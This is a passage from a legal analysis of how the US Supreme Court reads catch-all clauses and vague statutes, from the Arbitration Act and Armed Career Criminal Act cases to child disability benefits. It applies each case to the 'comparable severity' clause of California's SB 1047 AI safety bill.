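Justice John Paul Stevens described the exemption's history in his own dissent. The president of the seamen's union had opposed the original bill, fearing that courts would force workers into arbitration. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, suggested the exemption's wording in case anyone objected to including workers' contracts, and organized labor dropped its opposition after Congress added it. Seamen may therefore come first on the list because their union complained. If so, the drafters were not thinking of a common idea that a judge could infer from the items.

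Souter's objection applies to many lists, including SB 1047's. Drafters may name biological weapons and cyberattacks to illustrate a kind of harm, or because they most want to be sure of covering those harms. The text of a list rarely shows which. *Circuit City* treats the items as illustrations, and its critics object that the word "transportation" appears nowhere in the exemption. The Regulatory Review's *Bissonnette and the Future of Federal Arbitration* calls the transportation requirement "atextual", and Stevens accused the majority of essentially rewriting the clause.

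### Baggage, bread and state lines

The Court did not fully define "transportation worker" in 2001, and the next disputes were about that phrase. Latrice Saxon supervised ramp agents, who load and unload planes, for Southwest Airlines at Chicago's Midway airport, and often loaded cargo herself, up to three shifts a week. She sued over unpaid overtime, and Southwest asked for arbitration. The Seventh Circuit held that cargo loaders were exempt, which conflicted with an earlier Fifth Circuit decision.

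Both sides relied on *ejusdem generis*. Saxon argued that seamen and railroad employees work in a transport industry, whatever their job, so the exemption should cover nearly everyone at an airline. Her reading could have included employees who schedule shifts or design Southwest's website. Southwest argued that seamen work on board a ship, so the exemption should cover only workers who travel with the goods across a border, such as pilots.

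In *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Saxon* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected both traits but still ruled for Saxon, 8–0, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett not taking part. Justice Clarence Thomas explained that in 1925 "seamen" meant people who worked on board, not everyone a shipping company employed, so the two listed groups could not share Saxon's trait. Southwest's trait failed because the airline conceded that "railroad employees" was ambiguous and might include people who never rode a train. Thomas wrote that a court may not narrow a catch-all clause by using an attribute found in only one of the listed items. The trait he accepted was a direct role in moving goods across borders, which includes loading a plane bound for another state.

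This rule would have helped California's attorney general in a case about SB 1047. The limit to "critical infrastructure" appears only in the bill's cyberattack item, and the limit to "limited human oversight" only in its autonomous-crime item. Under the reasoning in *Saxon*, neither limit could narrow the comparable-severity clause through *ejusdem generis*. A developer could still argue, under a separate rule, that a broad reading makes those limits redundant. California courts also don't have to follow federal courts when they interpret a California law.

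*Saxon* also interprets the word "other" in another part of the Arbitration Act, which covers agreements about wharfage (fees for using a wharf), supplies for ships, collisions and "any other matters in foreign commerce". Thomas reasoned that "other" shows Congress thought of the listed items as matters in foreign commerce too. The same reasoning supports the wider reading of "public safety and security" in SB 1047.

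The Court did not decide whether a worker who only supervises loading is exempt. In a footnote, it mentioned that appeals courts had exempted drivers who handle the last leg of Amazon deliveries but not drivers who deliver food for Grubhub, and it declined to rule on either group.

Two years later, in *Bissonnette v. LePage Bakeries Park St., LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court dealt with workers who moved goods for a company outside the transport industry. Neal Bissonnette and Tyler Wojnarowski owned the rights to distribute baked goods in parts of Connecticut for Flowers Foods, a large bakery company. They sued over wages, and the Second Circuit sent them to arbitration because they were "in the bakery industry". It counted a company as part of the transport industry only if the company earned its revenue mainly from moving goods or passengers.

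All nine justices rejected this requirement. According to the official summary of the opinion, seamen and railroad employees are linked because both are transportation workers, so the test is what the worker does, not what the employer sells. An industry test would also raise what the summary calls "arcane riddles", such as whether a pizza delivery company makes its money from pizza or from delivery. Courts might need extensive evidence about a company's finances before they could decide whether a case belonged in court or in arbitration. Flowers had suggested another shared trait, that both groups worked in industries with their own regulatory systems in 1925. Chief Justice John Roberts thought it "strange" to infer an industry test from a clause with no industry-specific language (Mann 2024, *Justices exempt bakery-truck drivers from arbitration requirement*).

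The Court did not decide whether Bissonnette and Wojnarowski were transportation workers. It sent the case back, and Flowers could still make its other arguments for arbitration.

The most recent case also involved Flowers. Angelo Brock collected its products from a Colorado warehouse and delivered them to shops around Denver without leaving the state. He sued in 2022, claiming that Flowers underpaid its distributors. Flowers proposed a bright-line rule that would exempt workers only if they cross state lines or handle a vehicle that does, for instance by unloading it.

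On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously refused to adopt this rule in *Flowers Foods, Inc. v. Brock*. Justice Neil Gorsuch imagined a bakery that uses three drivers to deliver a truckload of snack cakes to a customer in another state. Driver 1 takes the cakes to the border, Driver 2 carries them ten feet across, and Driver 3 takes them to the customer. Under the rule Flowers wanted, only Driver 2 would be engaged in interstate commerce. Gorsuch thought that could not be right, because the delivery depended on all three.

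He also cited *The Daniel Ball* (1871), in which the Court held that a steamer that never left Michigan was engaged in interstate commerce because it carried goods bound for or arriving from other states. Flowers objected that the old cases interpreted the Constitution rather than the Arbitration Act. Gorsuch accepted that the two differ in scope, but he thought the cases were good evidence of what the words meant to an ordinary person in 1925.

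The *Brock* opinion never mentions *ejusdem generis*. It relies on dictionaries and old cases to work out what "engaged in interstate commerce" meant, and mentions the limit to transportation workers only in passing. The Court could do this because the catch-all clause contains its own test. Once the Court had decided in 2001 which kind of worker the clause covers, it mostly had to apply the clause's own words.

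The Court held narrowly that a driver on an in-state leg of an interstate journey can qualify "at least sometimes", but did not say when. It also left open whether it matters that Brock worked through a company he owned, or that he bought the goods from Flowers before selling them to shops. Lower courts have found both kinds of fact relevant.

Lawyers at the firm Foley & Lardner had filed a brief asking the Court for clear boundaries. Their article, *Flower Foods Inc. v. Brock* (2026), complains that the Court again declined to explain what a "direct", "necessary" or "active" role in commerce means. Lower courts have had to guess, and the article argues that some have exempted too many workers. The Ninth Circuit has exempted warehouse workers who move products within a single building, and workers who fuel planes but never touch cargo. The article suggests that the justices could probably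 agree on little except that the rule Flowers wanted was too narrow.

Part of this complaint seems unfair, since Flowers asked only about its bright-line rule and the Court answered that question. But the decision does leave practical uncertainty. Bloomberg Government's *Justices' Ruling Will Help Gig Workers Take Companies to Court* (2026) predicts that the decision will help drivers for Amazon Flex, while the outcome for many Instacart and DoorDash workers remains uncertain. The rejected rule would have let most drivers work out their own position quickly, but it would also have excluded Drivers 1 and 3, whose work was as necessary as Driver 2's. The Court preferred coverage that fit the statute's words, which made the outcome somewhat less predictable.

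These cases also show that a ruling without dissent can be hard to predict. No justice dissented in the 2022, 2024 or 2026 cases, but one of them arose because two appeals courts had disagreed, and in another the Court rejected the reasoning of a third appeals court. A company that asked its lawyers about cargo loaders in 2021 could have received opposite answers in Texas and Illinois.

### "Otherwise" and the attack on the Capitol

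A catch-all clause can also begin with "otherwise", as in the criminal law at issue in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). Joseph Fischer was in the mob that attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Congress was certifying the presidential election. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024), one of the charges against him was under this law, which punishes anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding".

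The words before "otherwise" caused the difficulty. A comment in the *George Washington Law Review*, also titled *Fischer v. United States*, quotes both parts of the law. The first part punishes anyone who corruptly alters, destroys or conceals a record, document or other object to keep it from being used in an official proceeding. The second part contains the "otherwise" clause, and both parts carry up to 20 years in prison. The second part seems to cover a riot that stops a session of Congress if it is read alone, but it might cover only other ways of interfering with evidence if it is read as a continuation of the first.

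Six justices chose a reading close to the second one. They required prosecutors to show that the defendant had impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Statutory Interpretation — Textualism — Fischer v. United States* (2024) describes this as a refusal to treat the clause as a general obstruction law. Surplusage was again part of the reasoning. Other subsections of the same statute cover tampering that involves force, deception or harassment, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a general ban on obstruction would make them largely redundant.

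Barrett dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. In a passage quoted in National Review, she accused the majority of "textual backflips" and of "snipping words from one subsection and grafting them onto another". The article adds that the two parts use different verbs with different objects, and that only the first requires an intent to impair evidence. It also describes as surprising the majority's reliance on *Begay v. United States*, an earlier decision about a sentencing clause that the Court later struck down as too vague.

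Barrett's broader point matters more for AI laws. She admitted that Congress wasn't thinking of anything like January 6 when it passed the law in 2002, and she didn't blame it for that "failure of imagination". But she wrote that "statutes often go further than the problem that inspired them" (quoted in Above the Law's *Actually, Amy Coney Barrett's Dissent In The January 6th Case Is Fire*). Legislatures add catch-all clauses largely because they know they can't imagine everything. If a court limits the clause to the problem they did imagine, the clause adds little to the list. This is a serious objection to requiring similarity in kind under every catch-all clause, and it would have been a good argument for reading SB 1047's clause broadly.

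The majority in *Fischer* had a better reason for caution than a court would have had with SB 1047. A broad reading would have exposed a wide range of people, possibly including some protesters and lobbyists, to long prison terms, since the law also covers anyone who corruptly "influences" a proceeding. SB 1047 relied mainly on civil remedies against a few large companies.

### Two missing bags and "any other law enforcement officer"

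The Court doesn't always narrow a catch-all clause. Abdus-Shahid Ali, a federal prisoner, left two duffle bags with staff in Atlanta before his transfer to a prison in Kentucky. When the bags arrived, several items were missing, including two copies of the Qur'an and a prayer rug. He valued the missing items at $177 and sued the government.

People can normally sue the United States for property that its employees lose through negligence. But the law makes an exception when the property is detained by "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". (Excise is a tax on particular goods, such as alcohol.) Ali argued that the last five words covered only officers who were enforcing customs or excise laws. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion, six appeals courts had read the words to cover all law enforcement officers, and five had limited them to officers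 doing customs or excise work.

In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with the six, five to four, so Ali could not sue. Thomas emphasized the word "any", which the relevant passage uses four times. He declined to apply *ejusdem generis*, partly because the phrase had one specific category and one general one instead of a list. He also wrote that it was "not apparent what common attribute connects the specific items". He accepted the redundancy because Congress might have mentioned customs officers just to remove doubt. Souter had made almost the same argument about seamen in 2001, and Thomas had joined the majority that rejected it.

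Kennedy, dissenting this time, thought the common attribute was easy to find. Customs and excise officers collect revenue and search people and goods at the border. On his reading, the clause would also cover other officers while they did this work, such as FBI agents helping with a border search. Thomas replied in a footnote that it was far from obvious when an officer helping at the border is acting in a customs capacity, which he thought showed how hard Kennedy's limit would be to define.

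Justice Stephen Breyer wrote a separate dissent about the word "any". In his example, quoted in the ABA Journal, he tells his wife that there isn't any butter, meaning that there is none in the refrigerator, not that there is none in town. The example is persuasive about how people talk, but it doesn't identify the limit in *Ali*, where the parties, unlike Breyer and his wife, disagreed about what "any" covered.

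*Ejusdem generis* would apply more easily to SB 1047's clause than to the clause in *Ali*, because SB 1047's clause follows three separate items and begins with "other" rather than "any other". A developer could use both differences to argue for a narrow reading. The attorney general's best answer would be that California's legislature chose severity as the measure of likeness, while Congress gave no measure in the customs law.

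### Choosing the shared trait

In each of these cases, the outcome largely followed from one step. Once a judge had chosen the trait that the listed items share, or decided that they didn't need to share one, the rest was fairly easy. Here are the main candidates for seamen and railroad employees:

| Proposed shared trait | Who proposed it | Who else would be exempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | Adams | Nearly all employees | Rejected, 2001 |
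| They do transportation work | Most federal appeals courts | Cargo loaders, some delivery drivers | Adopted, 2001 |
| They work in a transport industry | Saxon | Airline schedulers and web designers | Rejected, 2022 |
| They travel with the goods across borders | Southwest | Pilots, but not cargo loaders | Rejected, 2022 |
| Their industries had special regulatory systems in 1925 | Flowers | Workers in other industries of that kind | Rejected, 2024 |

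All of these traits are plausible, since seamen and railroad employees have many things in common, and a judge can describe any of them more broadly or more narrowly. *Ejusdem generis* requires the judge to find a common trait but doesn't specify how general it should be. A very general trait, such as working for a living, makes the clause cover almost everyone and the listed items redundant, while a very specific one makes it cover almost nobody beyond the listed workers.

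The Court requires a trait to belong to every listed item (*Saxon*). The trait also shouldn't make the items redundant (*Circuit City*), although a majority accepted redundancy in *Ali*. It counts against a trait if courts would need a long inquiry into a company's business to apply it (*Bissonnette*). These limits help, but several traits can usually satisfy all of them.

That is also true of SB 1047's list, so the $600 million voice-cloning fraud would remain a hard case, and neither a developer nor the attorney general could have resolved it from the Supreme Court's decisions.

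The justices' votes suggest that the rule doesn't constrain them much. Seven justices sat in both *Circuit City* and *Ali*. Only Kennedy favored the narrow reading of the catch-all clause both times, and only Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg always favored the broad one. The other five switched. Antonin Scalia and Thomas read the clause narrowly against Adams and broadly against Ali, while Stevens, Souter and Breyer read it broadly for Adams and narrowly for Ali, which would have let both men go to court.

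Two cases can't prove that judges choose a theme to suit the result they want, though this pattern fits that suspicion. The wording of the two statutes also differed. In another footnote in *Ali*, the Supreme Court explained *Circuit City* as a case about "in commerce", a term of art with an established narrow meaning. The distinction is fair, but it gives *ejusdem generis* a smaller role in *Circuit City* than Kennedy did.

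### How drafters and ordinary people read lists

Courts often defend *ejusdem generis* as a guide to what legislators meant or to how ordinary people understand a text. Researchers have tested both claims empirically.

Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman surveyed 137 congressional staff lawyers for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). The staff generally accepted the idea that items in a list relate to one another, even when they did not know the rule's Latin name. They were much less sympathetic to the rule against surplusage because, they said, drafters often repeat themselves on purpose, either to be sure of covering something or to satisfy a legislator or interest group that wants a particular word. This supports Souter's account of the Arbitration Act, and it weakens every argument that a broad reading of a catch-all clause must be wrong because it makes a listed item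 redundant. The survey covered only Congress, and drafters in Sacramento may work differently.

In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse asked about 4,500 people in the United States, along with a group of law students, to apply rules in short hypothetical scenarios. Participants tended to read general words at the end of a list in line with *ejusdem generis*. They also tended to limit words such as "any" and "all" to whatever was relevant in context, which favors Breyer's reading of "any" over Thomas's.

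There is reasonable evidence that people without legal training read catch-all clauses narrowly. But people can agree that a clause has a limit and still disagree about where it lies. Both sides in *Saxon* accepted that the exemption covered only workers like seamen and railroad employees, but they proposed incompatible tests.

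## The Armed Career Criminal Act clause that was struck down as too vague

Courts usually tolerate some disagreement about where a catch-all clause ends. But in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), six Supreme Court justices decided that a clause in the Armed Career Criminal Act, a federal sentencing law, had caused too much disagreement, and they struck it down as void for vagueness. Like SB 1047's comparable-severity clause, it followed a short list and set a level of seriousness without naming a type. A developer challenging SB 1047's clause as too vague would probably have cited *Johnson* first.

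### The clause and the sentence that depended on it

Federal law prohibits people with felony convictions from possessing guns. At the time of these cases, the usual maximum sentence for breaking that rule was 10 years. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the sentence to between 15 years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" or a serious drug offense. A judge's classification of one old conviction could therefore add at least five years to a person's sentence.

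18 U.S.C. § 924(e)(2)(B) defines a "violent felony" as a crime punishable by more than a year in prison that falls under either of two parts. Part (i) covers crimes whose legal definition includes the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against a person. Part (ii) covers any crime that "is burglary, arson, or extortion, involves use of explosives ...". The catch-all clause is the text from "or otherwise" onward.

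In 1990 the Supreme Court told judges to classify a defendant's earlier crime by its legal definition and to ignore the facts of the particular offense, a method called the categorical approach. This is manageable for burglary, since a judge can compare a state's definition of burglary with a standard one. Under the catch-all clause, the judge had to imagine an "ordinary case" of the crime, estimate how dangerous it would be, and decide whether that was dangerous enough.

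### Attempted burglary and the closest listed crime

Between 2007 and 2011, the Supreme Court applied the clause to four crimes and changed its test as it did so. In *James v. United States* (2007), it held by five votes to four that Alphonso James's Florida conviction for attempted burglary of a home was for a violent felony. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, asked whether the risk was "comparable to that posed by its closest analog" on the list, which was completed burglary. He reasoned that burglary is dangerous mainly because someone may confront the burglar, and that this can happen as easily on the doorstep as indoors. He added that attempts might even be riskier, because those that lead to a conviction are often the ones somebody interrupted.

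James had relied on *ejusdem generis* to argue that the clause should exclude attempts, because the listed crimes were all completed crimes. Alito answered that a failed attempt to blow up a building still "involves use of explosives". He thought it was more relevant that the listed crimes, while not technically crimes against people, all create a significant risk of hurting them.

In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that the closest-analog test works only when there is a close analog. He asked whether drunk driving is more like burglary, arson, extortion or a crime with explosives. He also imagined a crime that most resembles arson but is much less dangerous, though still more dangerous than burglary. It would be odd to exclude that crime when Congress had included burglary. Scalia would have found the least dangerous crime on the list and required every unlisted crime to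 be at least as dangerous. This matches the lower of the two possible minimums for SB 1047's clause. Alito replied that Scalia's approach would hardly help, because without statistics no judge could tell whether escaping from prison is riskier than burglary.

Both objections seem right, and both would apply to SB 1047. If criminals used a model in a cyberattack that did $700 million of damage to a chain of department stores, the closest listed harm would be a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and a court could compare the two fairly easily. But if a model wrecked an election, it would be unclear whether the court should compare the result with a nerve-gas attack, a power failure or a crime spree.

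### Drunk driving and similarity in kind

Scalia's example reached the Court a year later. Larry Begay had threatened his aunt and sister with a rifle, and he had a dozen New Mexico convictions for driving under the influence of alcohol, which becomes a felony on the fourth offense. Writing for five justices in *Begay v. United States* (2008), Justice Stephen Breyer accepted that drunk driving is extremely dangerous and noted that alcohol-related crashes had killed more than 17,000 people in the United States in 2006. He still held that the clause did not cover drunk driving, because it was "simply too unlike" the listed crimes.

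Breyer limited the clause to crimes that resemble the listed ones "in kind as well as in degree of risk posed". He reasoned that if Congress had wanted to cover every risky crime, it would not have needed examples. If the examples were there only to show how much risk was enough, Congress would surely have picked crimes whose risk was easier to judge. He wrote that the listed crimes typically involve "purposeful, 'violent,' and 'aggressive' conduct", which suggests a person who might deliberately shoot someone. A drunk driver need not intend any harm. Without this limit, Breyer warned, the 15-year minimum could apply to reckless polluters and to sailors whose inattention causes an accident.

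Scalia agreed that Begay should win but thought the majority had made up its test. He read the word "otherwise" to mean that unlisted crimes had to resemble the listed ones only in posing a serious risk of injury. He asked whether an intentional crime could pose a "serious risk" and a negligent one not, if both carried a 50 percent risk of death.

But Scalia also had trouble applying his own test, because he could not work out whether drunk driving was riskier than burglary. A judge would need to know the deaths per drunken trip, not just the annual total, and similar figures for burglary were probably even harder to find. Scalia voted for Begay because courts resolve such doubts in a criminal defendant's favor. Alito, in dissent, compared the annual totals instead. He noted that burglaries had never led to more than 123 murders a year between 1996 and 2006, far fewer than the deaths from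 drunk driving.

So the two justices both wanted to compare crimes by degree but measured it differently. Scalia's way fits the statute better, since "conduct" suggests a single act. But the same choice would arise under SB 1047 for a model that does a little harm in each of millions of conversations.

*Begay* would also have helped a developer who wanted a court to read SB 1047's clause narrowly. Although the federal clause mentioned only a level of risk, the majority required other crimes to be similar in kind to the listed ones, partly because the list would otherwise have been redundant. A developer would have made the same argument about SB 1047's list.

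### Prison no-shows and car chases

Breyer's test for similarity in kind still required courts to picture how people typically commit a crime. In *Chambers v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court turned to statistics. Deondery Chambers had failed to report to prison in Illinois, and the government argued that people who avoid prison may fight the officers who come for them. The US Sentencing Commission, which collects data on federal sentences, had found 160 federal cases of failure to report over two years, and none involved violence. The government pointed to three violent cases over 30 years. At 80 cases a year, there would have been about 2,400 federal cases in that time, so about 1 in 800 would have been violent. Counting state cases would make the proportion even smaller. The Court held that failing to report was not a violent felony.

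This is the most convincing of the four decisions because the Court had a report that put the risk close to zero. Few crimes have such a report, and Scalia later asked what judges were supposed to do about the tens of thousands of state and federal crimes that nobody had studied.

In *Sykes v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court considered whether fleeing from the police in a car is a violent felony. Marcus Sykes had woven through traffic, driven on the wrong side of the road and hit the back of a house. Under the categorical approach, however, the Court had to consider Indiana's crime of vehicle flight in general rather than what Sykes himself had done. That crime also covered a driver who continued for a mile before pulling over.

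Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, decided that the crime was a violent felony. He thought common sense was enough to show this and used statistics to confirm it. A study of 7,737 police chases had found 313 injuries to police and bystanders, or about 4.0 per 100 chases, compared with 3.2 per 100 burglaries and 3.3 per 100 arsons. The gap is less than one injury per 100 crimes, and the study counted chases that police agencies had reported, which may not represent everything that Indiana's law covered.

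Kennedy also limited Breyer's "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" test to crimes of negligence, recklessness or strict liability (crimes that require no guilty intent). For other crimes, the level of risk would usually decide whether the clause applied. Breyer joined this opinion. The Court had compared crimes by degree of risk in 2007, added a comparison by kind of crime in 2008, and mostly dropped that second comparison by 2011. Scalia joked in dissent that the Court tried to fit in a case on the clause in "about every second or third volume" of its reports, a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Scalia's Sykes Dissent*.

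### Why the Court gave up

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, after telling undercover agents that he had made explosives and planned to attack the Mexican consulate in Minnesota. The lower courts counted one of his three earlier convictions, for possessing a short-barreled shotgun, as a violent felony and gave him 15 years. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court only whether the catch-all clause covered that crime, but after the first argument the justices asked both sides to return and address whether the clause was constitutional.

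Scalia, now writing for the majority, found two uncertainties. The first was how to estimate a crime's risk, because judges had to imagine an "ordinary case" of the crime. He asked whether an ordinary witness tamperer offers a bribe or threatens violence. A judge also had to imagine what happened next. The clause gave judges no way to decide which of the burglaries imagined in *James* was ordinary: Alito's, in which the burglar was armed and a homeowner gave chase, or Scalia's, in which someone shouted "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar ran away.

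The clause also left unclear how much risk was enough. The phrase "serious potential risk" is imprecise by itself, and because of the word "otherwise", judges had to interpret it in light of the four listed crimes, whose own risks were unclear. A burglar may enter an occupied house at night or an empty one during the day, and an extortionist may threaten to break someone's legs or to post embarrassing letters. Scalia added that the listed crimes were not much more alike in kind than in degree of risk, so *Begay* had not solved the problem.

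Johnson's shotgun also raised the question of whether a judge should consider only the chance that it might go off by accident, or also the chance that its owner would later use it in a robbery. Burglary and extortion were on the list even though any injury usually comes some time after the criminal act. But the clause set no limit on how remote the injury could be.

The Supreme Court was especially troubled that lower courts disagreed about what question to ask. Some judges assessed a conspiracy by the danger of the agreement alone, while others also considered the chance that the conspirators would carry it out. This is worse than disagreement about close cases, which even clear laws produce. Scalia accepted that each uncertainty might be tolerable by itself, but he thought that together they left judges guessing.

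The government argued that some crimes were obviously risky. Scalia replied that a law can be too vague even if it has some clear applications. The Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been unreasonable.

Alito was the only justice who would have upheld Johnson's sentence. He would have saved the clause by applying it to what each defendant had actually done. The statute refers to the "element" of a crime in part (i) but to "conduct" in the catch-all clause, which he took to mean real events. He also thought his reading was fairer. Suppose people get hurt in 10 percent of violations of one law and 90 percent of violations of another. Under the categorical approach, a very dangerous violation of the first law might not count, while a harmless violation of the second would.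 Alito thought Johnson's conduct clearly qualified because Johnson had possessed the shotgun while dealing drugs in a public parking lot.

The majority declined to abandon the categorical approach, partly because the government had not asked it to. That reason is weak, as Alito pointed out, because the court had raised the vagueness question itself. The majority had better reasons from the 1990 decision. The Act counts previous "convictions", which suggests that Congress cared about the crime of conviction, and a judge often can't reconstruct the facts behind an old guilty plea. Rory Little asked on SCOTUSblog whether the categorical approach was "the real problem", and it was probably most of the problem. The words "serious potential risk" are no vaguer than those in many laws that nobody has challenged successfully.

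### Deportation, gun crimes and sentencing advice

The Court soon applied *Johnson* outside criminal sentencing. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident with two California burglary convictions, for committing a "crime of violence". Immigration law borrowed that term from a criminal statute, where it included any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this clause was too vague because judges had to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and then decide whether its risk met an unclear threshold.

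The government made two arguments that would also matter for AI laws. The first was that deportation is a civil matter, so a more lenient vagueness test should apply. Justice Elena Kagan and three other justices rejected this because deportation is such a severe penalty. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, saw no good reason to be lenient with civil laws in general, and said that a civil penalty such as losing a business license can be worse than many criminal ones. The government's second argument was that this clause, unlike the one in *Johnson*, did not follow a confusing list of crimes. Kagan answered that the list's failure to cure the vagueness in *Johnson* did not mean the list had caused it.

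*United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned a law that adds years in prison for using a gun in a "crime of violence". The law defined that term almost exactly as the one in *Dimaya* did. This time the government asked the Court to judge the defendant's actual conduct, much as Alito had suggested. Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, accepted that this would avoid the vagueness problem. But he read "by its nature" as referring to the crime in general, and he refused to rewrite the law to save it.

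The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which advise judges on how long a sentence should be, had copied the Armed Career Criminal Act's catch-all clause. In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the Court declined to extend *Johnson* to them. It held that nobody could challenge the guidelines as void for vagueness, because they only guide a judge's choice within limits that other laws set. The same reasoning might also have protected the state's non-binding guidance under SB 1047 from vagueness claims, though *Beckles* was about sentencing.

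### Harms that have happened and harms that have not

How much *Johnson* would have helped a developer depends on when someone applies SB 1047's clause. If the $600 million voice-cloning fraud had already happened, a court would know who lost money, how much they lost and what the model contributed. It would still have to decide whether the fraud was comparable in severity to the listed harms, but it wouldn't first have to imagine a typical fraud.

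Scalia's opinion specifically protects laws like this. The government had filed a 99-page appendix of laws with similar wording and warned that they might be struck down too. Scalia replied that almost all of those laws concern what a particular person did on a particular occasion. In general, he wrote, "we do not doubt the constitutionality" of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct". He accepted that people's fates often depend on their judging some matter of degree correctly.

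SB 1047's list would also have been more useful than the one in *Johnson*. Scalia compared the federal list to "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue" followed by other shades of red, where navy blue makes the reader less sure what counts as red. SB 1047's list included measures of severity, $500 million of damage and mass casualties. Even without a definition of "mass casualties", a court could compare 3,000 deaths with that measure much more confidently than it could compare drunk driving with burglary. But for lost votes or emotional distress, it would have nearly as little basis for comparison as the judges in *Begay* had.

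A developer deciding whether to release a model would have been in a worse position. Suppose its tests show that the model writes unusually persuasive political messages. The developer has to imagine who might use the model and how. One employee might picture a few thousand posts that everyone ignores, while another pictures a forged confession the night before an election, followed by riots and a disputed result. Their disagreement closely resembles the one about the burglar and the homeowner. The developer then has to decide whether the risk is "unreasonable" and whether the outcome would be comparable in severity to the listed harms. The developer would therefore be uncertain about both the probability and the threshold, and the Court condemned a similar combination in *Johnson*.

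However, the judges in *Johnson* had to imagine an ideal version of a crime and could not use the facts of any real one, whereas a developer has an actual model it can test and knows what safeguards it has added and who will have access. *Johnson* does not cast doubt on laws against reckless conduct, which also require people to think about harm that has not happened. For example, a driver can be reckless without hitting anyone. The attorney general would have argued that releasing a particular model is conduct on a particular occasion, and this seems correct.

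The developer's best precedent might have been *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), which Scalia cited in *Johnson*. Kentucky's antitrust laws had in effect prohibited companies from agreeing on a price above or below a product's "real value". The Court struck the laws down because businesses had to guess what that value would have been under imaginary conditions. The case suggests that a law can be too vague if it makes a business judge its actual conduct against something hypothetical.

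Thomas (2015), concurring in *Johnson v. United States*, recounts that the Court often used the vagueness doctrine against economic regulation in the early twentieth century, but that successful challenges of this kind later "largely fell by the wayside". He mentions a 1952 case in which the Court upheld a federal rule requiring drivers of trucks carrying dangerous chemicals to avoid tunnels, crowds and busy streets "so far as practicable". That rule is closer to SB 1047 than a sentencing law is, since it required a business to take precautions against an accident that might never happen. However, it punished only knowing violations, while SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases did not mention knowledge.

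### How strong a vagueness challenge would be

A challenge to the whole of SB 1047's catch-all clause, brought before anyone had enforced it, would probably have failed. Courts would probably have applied the looser vagueness test for civil economic regulation. After *Johnson*, a challenger no longer has to show that a law is vague in every application, but a developer would still have had to explain why a court couldn't apply the clause to real models and real disasters, many of which would be easy cases.

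*Dimaya* makes this a little less certain. If more justices came to share Gorsuch's view, the civil label would count for less. An order to withdraw a company's main product is a heavy penalty, but it isn't deportation, and Kagan and the three justices who joined her reasoning in full relied on how severe deportation is. An AI law would be much more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge if it sent executives to prison for misjudging "comparable severity" or if a state used it against political speech.

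The developer would have had a better chance by waiting until the attorney general enforced the clause in a difficult case. The strongest case would involve a careful developer, a release that had done little damage, and a claim that the model created an unreasonable risk of some harm that nobody measures in deaths or dollars. The developer could then fairly argue that it had no way to know what the clause prohibited. A judge could avoid the constitutional question by holding that the clause didn't cover that type of harm.

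Judges often rescue unclear laws by reading them narrowly. If a California court had required unlisted harms to resemble the listed ones in kind, it would have excluded some harms without necessarily making the clause clearer. Breyer tried this in *Begay*, and three years later the Court was still arguing about what his test meant. Limiting the clause by degree instead, such as with a minimum of $500 million or a stated number of deaths, would have given developers clearer notice. But it would also have excluded any harm without such a number, including some that the clause might otherwise have usefully covered.

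Even a successful challenge to SB 1047's catch-all clause might have changed fairly little. *Johnson* left the four listed crimes and the rest of the definition in force, and a court could probably have done the same with SB 1047, removing the catch-all clause and keeping the items on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime.

The timing of a challenge also matters. The Court rejected the vagueness argument against the federal clause in 2007 and 2011. Scalia's majority accepted it after what he called "nine years' experience" of trying to make the clause work, and relied on the conflicting decisions from that period. A new AI clause would have no such record, so a developer who sued in the first year could only predict that judges would disagree. After ten years, a developer might be able to cite conflicting decisions as evidence.

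## "Comparable severity" in disability benefits for children

No court has interpreted SB 1047's "comparable severity" clause, but the Supreme Court interpreted the same phrase in a different law in 1990. From 1974 to 1996, officials had to use the phrase to decide which children from poor families could receive federal disability benefits. After the ruling, the government applied the Court's interpretation to hundreds of thousands of children, and auditors counted the results.

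### Twenty-six words in parentheses

Congress created Supplemental Security Income (SSI) in 1972 to guarantee a minimum income to poor people who are over 65, blind or disabled. An adult counts as disabled if a lasting or fatal medical condition makes that person "unable to engage in any substantial gainful activity". Children aren't expected to work, so Congress gave them a separate test in a 26-word parenthesis, which covered a child with any "medically determinable physical or mental impairment of comparable severity".

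Congress never explained what it meant by "comparable severity". The House wanted to include children in the program and the Senate did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026), the Senate agreed to include them, but none of the reports on the bill discussed the phrase's meaning. A history on the Social Security Administration's website quotes a senator who complained in 1976 that the states had received no federal direction and were adopting "their own widely varying guidelines". The agency published its rules for children in 1977.

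### Five steps for adults and a list for children

The agency used five steps to decide whether an adult was disabled:

1. If the person is already doing substantial work, the agency denies the claim.
2. The agency also denies it if the impairment won't last long enough or doesn't significantly limit the person's ability to work.
3. If the impairment matches or equals one on the agency's list, the person qualifies without further questions.
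4. If it does not, the agency asks whether the person can still do his or her past work, and denies the claim if so.
5. Finally, it asks whether the person can do any other work in the national economy, given his or her age, education and experience. Someone who can't do such work qualifies.

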